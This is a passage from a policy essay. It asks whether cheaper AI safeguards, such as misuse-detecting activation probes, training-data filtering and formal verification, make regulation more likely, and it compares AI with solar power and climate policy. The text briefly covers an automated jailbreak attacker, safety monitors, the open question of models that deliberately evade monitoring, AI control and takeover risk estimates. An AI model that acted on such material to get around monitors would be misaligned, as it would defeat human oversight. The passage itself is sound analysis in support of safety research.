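In November 2026 another developer, Reflection AI, published results for its own probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Reflection's model Beam to detect people using it as an agent for criminal hacking. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The team trained it on more than a million labeled passages from agents' sessions, using a version of Anthropic's method for weighting tokens.

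The team set the probe's alarm threshold to flag at most 5 percent of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in the main test, compared with 72.7 percent for a monitor that used the large language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The probe also flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless test sessions, which were chosen to be hard to judge. That rate would be far too high for a commercial service, but on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions the probe flagged 0.56 percent.

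The comparison with Kimi K3 somewhat favors the probe, because the probe had trained on a million examples of this one task, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that the team had only instructed to look for misuse. On single requests, where the monitor could not follow a long session, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when the team allowed few false alarms. The result therefore shows that a cheap specialized monitor can beat an expensive general one at the task it was trained for.

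The probe would also have caught most of the recorded attacks that had succeeded on Beam, reducing the attacker's success rate from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent. But the attacker, an automated system, got no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt.

Reflection measured the effect of the probe on a working service, which indicates its cost better than a count of operations does. The team ran Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for up to 64 simultaneous users. The system held back each token until the probe had scored it. Running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced total output by 0.6 percent, but because of the extra chip, each unit of output needed about 26 percent more hardware. When the probe shared one of the original four GPUs, output fell by 4.8 percent, each unit of output needed about 5 percent more hardware, and the typical wait for the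 first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

The arrangement with the seemingly lower figure is therefore the more expensive one, unless one extra GPU can score the output of many others, which the team did not test. Even 5 percent is well above what one would expect from the number of operations. Anthropic's 1 percent covers only computing, and waiting and scheduling may add to it for a company that installs a similar system.

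Even so, a 5 percent loss is small compared with the cost of having a second large model read everything. Alfano and colleagues also released instructions for adding the probe to SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, which should make it cheaper to adopt at first. OpenAI has built probes too, as has Google DeepMind for its Gemini models, so the technique does not depend on anything specific to Anthropic.

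### Filtering the training data

A safeguard classifier is unusually well suited to large cost reductions because nearly all of its traffic is harmless, a crude check can identify most of that harmless traffic, and the guarded model has already done much of the computation the classifier needs. Other methods have only some of these advantages.

The closest parallel is removing dangerous material from a model's training text. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users who run a model on their own machines can switch off a classifier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

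Their filter was also a cascade. A program searched every document for 6,178 suspicious terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. It passed the documents with at least two of the terms, about 8 percent, to a small language model that classified them as dangerous or not. The whole process used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the main model. A variant that used the small language model only for the last phase of training used 0.61 percent.

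About 70 percent of the larger figure was preparation, such as producing examples to train the filter. The filtering itself took about 0.25 percent. It would have taken about 3 percent if the small language model had read every document, assuming that flagged documents are of average length. The share should fall for larger models. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much computing to train on the same text, but filtering that text takes the same amount of computing as before, so the overhead would be about 0.08 percent.

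As with Reflection's probe, the filter looks more expensive when measured by machine time than by number of operations. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is about 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours needed to train one model. Much of the gap between the two measures probably comes from the keyword search, which ordinary processors can do while the GPUs stand idle, so a better-organized run should need fewer GPU-hours.

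The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous text, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the request or found through a search tool. Developers also have to apply the filter before training, so it can't help with models already on the market.

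*Deep Ignorance* shows that a known method can be cheap, but unlike Anthropic's two papers, it does not show the cost falling over time. A developer pays for filtering only once per model, so the cost does not rise with use.

### Proofs that software is free of certain bugs

Formal verification has fallen more sharply in cost. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never writing to the wrong part of memory, for every input it might receive. A computer then checks each step of the proof. This could protect the software around an AI system, including the sandbox (the closed environment in which a company lets an agent work) and the systems that store the AI's parameters.

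Formal verification proofs have historically taken years of expert labor. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a day's work for each line of code.

Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that AI could change this because a small, reliable program can check a language model's proofs, reject any that are wrong, and make the model try again. A company can therefore use an unreliable AI to write the proofs without having to trust it or pay an expert to read its work.

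By October 2026, LLMs were doing formal verification on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

The 123 libraries and the 20 person-years are not directly comparable because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 team proved that its code does what a detailed specification requires. Claude's proofs cover a much narrower property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will not crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of the computer. This is valuable because attackers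 often exploit memory errors, but a library with such a proof can still give wrong results.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* offers a closer before-and-after comparison. The task was to translate 1,276 statements from a textbook on logic and programming into another formal language and prove each translation correct. AI models did nearly all of it. People solved six very difficult statements by hand in about two person-days, while the company estimated that the whole task would have taken three person-months without AI. That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction in labor, similar in size to the fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers. But this figure depends on the company's own estimate, leaves out the cost of running the models, and concerns textbook material rather than commercial software.

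People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the difficulty shifts to writing the specification and modeling the program correctly. This may be manageable for a sandbox, since engineers can list which files and connections an agent is allowed to use. It is much harder for the AI model inside, because nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its users" as a precise mathematical condition on billions of parameters.

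The saving also came largely from better general-purpose AI. This supports the idea that known methods can become much cheaper, but it weakens the case for having safety researchers work on reducing their cost. Some costs will fall anyway as AI companies improve their products, so researchers might spend two years reducing a cost that a new model could have reduced in a week.

### Testing AI agents

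The cost of testing agents is harder to reduce. METR often spends months of staff time on one set of tests, and a probe saves none of that time because most of the expense is human work rather than computing.

Progress in AI can make the tests more expensive. Suppose a tester times three people on each of 50 tasks to compare them with an agent. If each task takes an hour, the tester must pay for 150 hours of work. If agents have improved so much that only tasks taking an eight-hour day are hard enough to be informative, the tester must pay for 1,200 hours. The tester may need to replace the easy tasks each time a better model appears.

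Automation has already reduced part of the work of testing models. Reflection built an automated attacker to test Beam's defenses. The attacker succeeded on half of a set of harmful goals with at most 30 messages per goal, while an older automated method needed 131. With 256 messages, it succeeded on 84 percent, against 54 percent for the older method. A company can use this to find more weaknesses for the same money. But checking whether a model can be talked into something is easier to automate than measuring how well an agent does a job that takes a skilled person all day. The fourfold saving in messages is also much smaller than the savings on safeguard classifiers.

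### Misuse and misalignment

The largest savings in running cost have been in methods for preventing misuse by people. Anthropic's classifiers screen for users who want help with weapons, Reflection's probe screens for criminal hackers, and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* keeps knowledge of dangerous biology out of models that anyone can download. None of these results shows that developers can cheaply detect a model pursuing its own aims.

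Some of the techniques might help with that problem. Sharma and colleagues note that a developer could rewrite the constitution to cover misaligned behavior, and a cascade can screen an agent's actions as easily as a user's requests. But in Anthropic's and Reflection's tests, the attacks came from a person or a program, and the guarded model was not trying to defeat the monitor. Alfano and colleagues say it is an open question how robust monitoring is to a model that deliberately evades it.

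Formal verification helps against both dangers, because a sandbox without memory errors is harder for either an outside hacker or the agent inside to break. Tests of agents also serve both purposes, since the same hacking skills could help a criminal or help a misaligned model escape. But the tests most relevant to misalignment, such as tests for deception over a long task, are among those that still need the most human judgment. Developers may be able to reserve some expensive methods for a few high-risk tasks, so not every method has to become cheap. But a monitor that has to watch every agent all day needs a low running cost, and researchers have yet to show that one as cheap as Anthropic's probe would work on misaligned agents.

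## Whether cost is what holds AI regulation back

Anthropic cut its classifiers' overhead from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent within a year, so premise 1, that known safety methods can be made cheaper, holds in at least one case. Premise 2 is that cost is a main obstacle to such safeguards, and premise 3 is that companies and then governments act once cost falls. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have all built cheap probes without a law that names probes. This partly supports premise 3 for companies, but the premise is harder to confirm for governments.

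### How price enters the law

Courts already consider the price of a precaution when they decide whether someone was negligent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand heard a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor and sank while nobody was aboard. He had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant on it. His answer, now called the Hand formula, was that the owner owes a precaution when

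$$B < P \cdot L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ is the loss if it happens. If the precaution only makes an accident less likely, $P$ is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing to run its model, and a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, averting $5 million of expected harm a year. The developer has no duty to adopt the safeguard if it adds 23.7 percent to the computing bill, or $23.7 million, but does if it adds 1 percent, or $1 million. The safeguard's cost equals the harm it averts at an overhead of 5 percent, which is about how much extra hardware Reflection's probe needed when it shared a chip with the model.

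The saving changes the result only because the averted harm is between $1 million and $23.7 million. The developer would not have to adopt either version of the safeguard if it averted $500,000 of harm, and would have to adopt even the expensive one if it averted $100 million. Many people who disagree about AI risk would estimate the averted harm to be well below or well above that range, so a cheaper safeguard gives them little reason to change their minds about what the law should require.

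Negligence law also has gaps. It applies after the harm is done, and the victim has to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented it. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to guard against such a disaster.

Even so, a fall in price can create a legal duty without legislation. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled on tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but he held the owners liable anyway, partly because a reliable set had become available at small cost.

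Some statutes require "reasonable care", which leaves a court to decide what a careful company would have done. European laws often refer to the "state of the art", roughly the best methods that are proven and available. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires companies to consider the state of the art and the cost of implementation when choosing security measures. Under such clauses, a company's duty grows as safeguards become cheaper, and legislators do not have to name a method that may soon be out of date.

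Cost matters when a federal agency writes a rule. An executive order from 1993 requires agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of important new rules and to show that the benefits justify the costs. An order from January 2025 also tells them to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's cost, so an expensive rule is hard to issue even if its benefits are large. Neither order binds Congress, which can require a costly safeguard if it has the votes.

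### Automated compliance

The cost of proving compliance may fall without any work by safety researchers. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI agents will do much of what AI laws ask of companies. Agents could test a model, search it for weaknesses, watch for incidents, and write and file the required reports with the regulator. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects these costs to approach zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of them to remain, because automation cannot replace human testers where a rule requires them or shorten a mandatory wait, such as six months before releasing a model's parameters. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automation is necessary because manual methods will be too slow and expensive for systems that are so large and change so often.

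O'Keefe worries more that regulation will come too late, while Frazier worries more that it will come too early. As a compromise, they propose an "automatability trigger", under which the legislature passes a rule now but the rule takes effect only once compliance has become cheap.

Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports a model's parameters without authorization if the model makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking for this currently requires expert human testers, so the bill would come into force only one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent each. These figures are meant only as placeholders.

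The accuracy condition could be harder to meet than the price condition. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Somebody would first have to build most of those models. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that a malicious developer could use the test as a training signal to build a model that is good at making pathogens.

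The greater danger is that a model with the dangerous ability arrives before the cheap test does, so the rule is not yet in force when people need it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raised this with O'Keefe and Frazier in a podcast (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Scaling Laws*), and asked why legislators should not simply set a date, as they have done with car emissions before the technology existed. Frazier suggested combining the two approaches, so that the rule would take effect after 18 months or three years even if nobody had built the tool. Rozenshtein also asked why AI companies would build a tool that would bring a regulation into force. O'Keefe answered that other firms could build it on top of existing models, including open ones, and that antitrust law would probably forbid AI companies from agreeing to hold it back.

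O'Keefe and Frazier would also let companies use the tools as evidence of compliance. A company that properly installed an approved system might be presumed to have complied, or even be fully protected from negligence suits. This would give companies a strong reason to adopt a cheap method. But it would also protect a company whose approved tool had missed something, so the regulator would have to judge the tool correctly.

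The main limitation of the argument about price is that lower costs matter most to small companies, while the main American laws on catastrophic AI risk put most of their duties on large developers. In the podcast, O'Keefe imagined the cost of one evaluation falling from $1 million to $10,000, figures he made up for illustration. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI would hardly notice either cost. Frazier put a typical startup's spending at about $55,000 a month, and for such a firm the difference decides whether it can comply at all.

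### What AI laws require

The most prominent rules and bills on catastrophic risk mostly require companies to describe what they do. Few require a particular safeguard.

| Rule | Main duties | Particular safeguards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, a written safety plan, outside audits | Ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
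| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | None | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Risk assessment, suitable safeguards, security, incident reports | Suggests filters, among other options | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties |
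| Federal FRONTIER Act | Published safety framework, annual audits, outside assessment of the largest developers | None | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |

California's SB 1047 came closest to making a developer's legal duty depend on the price of a safeguard, because a court applying its reasonable-care clause could have considered what a filter cost. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, so it already spared small companies. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it. He wrote that small models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and he criticized the bill for applying strict standards to large models even when people used them for harmless tasks. He also warned about the effect on innovation, but his main objection was to which models and uses the bill covered.

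A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and focuses on disclosure. A developer that wrote in its framework that it used no safeguard classifier would not break the law by leaving one out. New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed a version that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the final law.

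The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks. One way to do this is to follow the code of practice, which calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, such as filtering the training data and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. Companies can choose other methods, so even these rules do not require them to install a classifier. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

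In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed feature was a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

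The sponsors then introduced one part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties grow with the size of the company, based on spending and income over a three-year period (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Section-by-Section Summary*). A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. One that has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion must also hire a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

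The summary includes no estimate of what any of this would cost. If an audit cost $3 million, it would add 0.9 percent to the AI spending of the smallest company required to have one, which spends about $333 million a year. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's latest classifiers, and only companies that can afford an audit would be required to have one.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This standard resembles the Hand formula, but the Hand formula compares the cost of a safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a model should bring $2 billion in benefits and $5 million in expected harm, and a $1 million safeguard would remove the harm. The developer would owe the safeguard under the Hand formula,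 but the precautions would be acceptable without it under the bill's definition because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

A cheap safeguard could still enter the law through another clause, which requires the developer's published framework to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" best practices. If most companies ran a probe because it cost them little, an auditor or regulator could ask why one company did not. This is close to the voluntary route that Karnofsky favors.

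Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored HB9925, and the House sent it to two committees on the day they introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with audits and incident reports, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

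### Cost and the rival explanations

At first, the record seems to fit the cost explanation well. Publishing a document is cheap, and the American laws that passed mostly require documents. Legislators also pay attention to who bears the cost, which is why nearly every bill has a threshold for computing or spending. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the June draft left most businesses that only use AI outside its direct scope. Opponents of regulation also cite cost. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group skeptical of AI-specific rules, argues that compliance costs shut smaller firms out of the market.

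But the preference for disclosure has another explanation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws first because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real danger. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block dangerous models. He attributes this change to AI's growing abilities, especially at hacking, and does not say that testing had become cheaper. Amodei runs a company that these laws would regulate, and he may prefer rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals can. Even so, his account fits the order of events at least as well as an explanation based on cost.

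If Amodei is right, making measurement cheaper would help most. A legislature that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one gains little from a cheaper filter, but a quick and reliable test would give it something to write into law. This is a stronger argument for Steinhardt's work on cheaper evaluation than for Anthropic's work on cheaper classifiers.

The timing of the European code also counts against a strong form of premise 2. Its drafters finished it in July 2025, when the lowest published overhead for Constitutional Classifiers was still 23.7 percent, and they already listed input and output monitoring among the suitable safeguards. They could do so partly because a firm that found filters too expensive could propose something else. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did not require classifiers, even though Anthropic had published its much cheaper system six months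 earlier. But six months is a short time in a legislature, and the bill leaves some details to later rules.

Some legislators have accepted far larger costs. California's official assessment put the initial cost of complying with its 2018 privacy law at about $55 billion, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. The assessment came out the year after the law passed, and California kept the law.

The price of safeguards was rarely the main issue in the federal dispute of 2026. The June draft ran into trouble over who should regulate, since it would have stopped states from enforcing or writing their own rules. The FRONTIER Act also bars new state duties on the subjects it covers. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its sponsors present this as a benefit, promising a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. Uniformity does reduce costs for companies, because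 they can prepare one set of reports. But a cheaper classifier would not settle whether California or the federal government should be in charge.

The White House objected to binding rules themselves. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a safety accord. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

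That accord is hard to reconcile with the cost explanation, because the companies agreed to pay for much of what the FRONTIER Act would require. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models, which surely cost it more than an audit. But the companies and the White House had not accepted an outside power to compel them. A voluntary promise does have a lower expected cost, since a company can drop it when business gets worse. But that difference comes from the loss of control under a legal requirement, which a cheaper safeguard reduces very little.

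Cost can include delay as well as the computing bill. Someone who fears that regulation will let China overtake the United States is worried about delay, which is part of the safety tax. Cost in this wider sense may well be the main obstacle to regulation, but cheaper classifiers do little to reduce delay.

Lack of public interest does not seem to be the obstacle. In an exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). Because the question combined the two subjects, many of these voters may have been thinking of a data center near their homes. The poll shows that people care, but not that they want classifiers or audits, and it does not measure how hard companies will resist. Democrats won both chambers, and Lau,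 Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe incoming committee chairs who promise investigations of AI companies. If the new Congress passes a law that the old one would not, the price of safeguards will probably have had little to do with it.

The record therefore supports a weak form of premise 2. Cost influences which companies a law covers, and it probably makes disclosure rules easier to pass than mandatory safeguards. It does not appear to be the main reason the United States lacks a binding federal law. The second half of premise 3 remains unproven, because none of these governments has required a particular safeguard after researchers made it cheap.

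### Shlegeris's objection

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has a more general reason for doubting that cost decides what companies do. In his safety-usefulness model, a developer spends its safety budget on the methods that add the most safety for the usefulness they sacrifice, so methods that sacrifice less usefulness let it get more safety from the same budget.

Shlegeris thinks the model works well in two situations. In one, the developer shares the safety researcher's beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some total cost, and the people pressing for safety choose which ones. Employees who threaten to resign might have that kind of influence. They know which measures work and can see from inside the company whether it keeps its word.

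The model doesn't hold when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs from the developer's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies those people at the lowest cost. Suppose a probe adds 1 percent to a company's costs and prevents half of the expected misuse, while a team that reads users' complaints adds 3 percent and prevents a tenth. For each percentage point of cost, the probe prevents 15 times as much misuse. But only someone with access to the AI's activations can check the probe, whereas a legislator can visit the team and a reporter can explain it in a sentence, so a company under political pressure may well choose the team.

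Shlegeris therefore suggests judging proposals by their political feasibility. He accepts that feasibility depends substantially on cost, but says other factors may matter more, such as how easily people understand a demand, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone can verify that the company has complied. A law adds further complications, because its drafters have to pick the safeguards in advance and company lobbyists may alter the text.

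A law could avoid some of this by limiting the risk and letting companies choose how to stay below the limit. They would then look for the cheapest way to do it, which would make cheaper methods as valuable as the simple model implies. Shlegeris considers such a law implausible. He expects AI companies to run something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of an AI takeover each year, and he thinks governments that agreed with him would respond far more drastically than by negotiating over the percentage. If a law did set a limit, he would expect the companies' risk assessments to be wrong.

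California's laws on children and technology fit his account. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits. Another law bars platforms from showing personalized feeds and autoplaying videos to users under 16. These laws require particular design choices, some of which probably cost the platforms advertising revenue. Parents understand and support these requirements, and an inspector can check most of them by opening the app. Safeguards against biological weapons have no comparable group of supporters who can see them working.

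The best reply is that price still affects how hard opponents fight. Say a proposed rule would require the developer with a computing bill of $100 million a year to use its safeguard for five years. If lobbying would reduce the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it is worth $23.7 million to the developer when the overhead is 23.7 percent, and $1 million when the overhead is 1 percent. A $2 million lobbying campaign would therefore be worth paying for only at the higher overhead. With a lower overhead, legislators would also hear fewer complaints from small firms, which tend to win more sympathy than large companies do. A low overhead is also easy to explain to voters.

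This reply is convincing when opponents stand to lose only the price of the safeguard, but they often stand to lose much more. A company just large enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day. If all of its revenue depended on its main model and the Commerce Department suspended that model for 45 days, the longest a provisional order can last, the company would lose about $205 million. It would have reason to fight the suspension power even if every safeguard were free. A good safeguard might make a suspension less likely, but the company would still have to trust the officials who decide.

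Rozenshtein told O'Keefe and Frazier that compliance costs are close to negligible for large companies, whose real objection may be to what a rule forbids. O'Keefe welcomed the point and replied that once compliance is cheap, people can argue about whether the rule is worth having, which he considers the more productive disagreement. That is a real gain, but a smaller one than we would expect if cost were what held regulation back, because the side that wants the rule could still lose.

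Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people installing cheap methods inside AI companies will be an important source of safety. But he has become less enthusiastic about relying on such methods, and now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He also favors techniques that work even when the company installing them is not sincere. For that reason he has long worked on AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Outsiders can check such limits more easily than they can check a model's intentions.

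## What other industries show about cost and regulation

No government has yet required a particular AI safeguard after researchers made it cheap, so people who defend premise 3 point to other industries. Steinhardt cites solar power and pasteurized milk, and Karnofsky cites cage-free eggs. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is another useful case, because governments signed it while chemical companies were still looking for substitutes. A case supports the premise if the safer product became cheap before the law passed. If the law came first and made the product cheap, the case suggests regulating early and letting companies find the savings.

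### Solar power and Wright's law

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of airplanes fell by a constant fraction each time the total number ever built doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law:

$$C(x) = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost when total production has reached $x_0$, $C(x)$ is the cost at total production $x$, and $b$ sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the fraction saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is $1 - 2^{-b}$. Studies of solar panels find an average learning rate of about 20 percent, which makes $b$ about 0.32. At that rate, if panels cost $1.00 per watt when total production reaches 100 gigawatts, they will cost $0.80 at 200 gigawatts and $0.64 at 400. Each further 20 percent cut takes twice as much new production as the one before.

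According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while the world's total solar capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 579,000. Capacity doubled almost 21 times, and the price fell by an average of about 24 percent with each doubling. A 20 percent fall per doubling would have brought the price down to only about $1 per watt.

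Most products, including bicycles and refrigerators, do not follow Wright's law. For those that do, it is hard to tell whether production lowers the price or a lower price increases production. Economists separated the two using records from the Second World War, when governments bought weapons because of the fighting, not because weapons had become cheap. Prices fell faster as wartime production grew, and the decline slowed again after the war. Demand can therefore drive costs down, but somebody has to buy the product while it is expensive.

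For solar power, much of that early demand came from subsidies. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for years and passed the cost on to electricity customers. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) reports that solar power then needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. That was many times the price of ordinary electricity. Jessika Trancik, an energy researcher at MIT, told MIT News that policies to expand the market account for about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels.

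Research also made solar panels much cheaper, especially early on. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) reports that the cost of a panel fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Over the same period, the share of sunlight that panels converted into electricity rose from 8 percent to 15.2 percent, and a typical factory's yearly output grew a thousandfold. In preliminary figures, Trancik credited research with about 70 percent of the early decline in cost. Between 2001 and 2012, research and larger factories each accounted for about 40 percent of the decline. These shares overlap with the 60 percent credited to market policies, because companies pay for research when they expect to sell the result.

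AI safeguards have so far become cheaper mainly through redesign, which is how Anthropic cut the computing its classifiers need about 29-fold in a year or so. For a fall that large at solar power's learning rate, production would have to double about 15 times, to roughly 35,000 times its starting level. The solar record is therefore weak evidence that AI companies have to buy expensive safeguards in bulk before the price can fall.

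Germany's renewable energy policy is better evidence of what governments do as prices change. In the early 2000s Germany aimed to get 20 percent of its electricity from renewable sources by 2020. It raised this target to 30 percent in the late 2000s, and by 2012 it had added a goal of at least 80 percent by 2050. Pahle and colleagues think the fall in cost was very likely essential to the 2050 goal. But the surcharge on electricity bills rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013, which raised the yearly charge for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours from €126 to €184. After a public outcry, the government replaced the fixed price paid to renewable generators with a premium that it later set by auction. It also exempted more than 2,100 companies from some or all of the surcharge.

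In Germany, the first law came when solar power was extremely expensive. The law helped make solar power cheap, and the low price allowed stricter targets. This sequence supports premise 3 for the later steps but not for the first.

### Policy sequencing

The German pattern is the basis of a theory called policy sequencing, which holds that governments can pass strict climate rules later if they support clean technology first. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argued that early support lowers the cost of the technology and creates companies and workers who will lobby for stricter rules because they profit from them. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls the result a "green spiral", which Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) describes as clean industry growth and more ambitious climate policy reinforcing each other. Meckling and colleagues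 also warned that companies may collect more subsidy than they need and that a country may get stuck with an inefficient policy.

Pahle and colleagues treat cost as one of four barriers to strict policy, along with opposition from established interests, weak institutions, and the fear that activity will move to places with looser rules. In their model, the highest barrier limits how strict a policy can be. Removing it lets policy tighten only until it meets the next one, and lowering any other barrier has no effect while the highest one remains. If the highest barrier to an American AI law is a president who opposes binding rules, a cheaper classifier will not make the law stricter until that changes.

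*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) is the broadest test of the theory. It covers large economies that had introduced a national carbon price, meaning a tax on emissions or a market in permits to emit. These countries adopted carbon pricing after all or almost all other kinds of climate policy, on average 5 to 18 years later. Those with more policies already in place tended to set a higher price.

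This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Linsenmeier and colleagues point out that a government already planning a carbon price might adopt other policies to prepare for it, so the planned price could explain the earlier policies. The sequences come only from countries that eventually adopted a price, so we can't tell from them how many countries introduce subsidies but never price carbon. The study also left out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because their data were incomplete. These countries were among the first to price carbon and would have been an especially useful check.

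More recent work is less encouraging. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues, including Meckling (2026), compared American climate strategies that reach the same long-run result. Strategies that started with subsidies later needed penalties about as large as those in a strategy that began with penalties. Subsidies may still make those penalties easier to pass.

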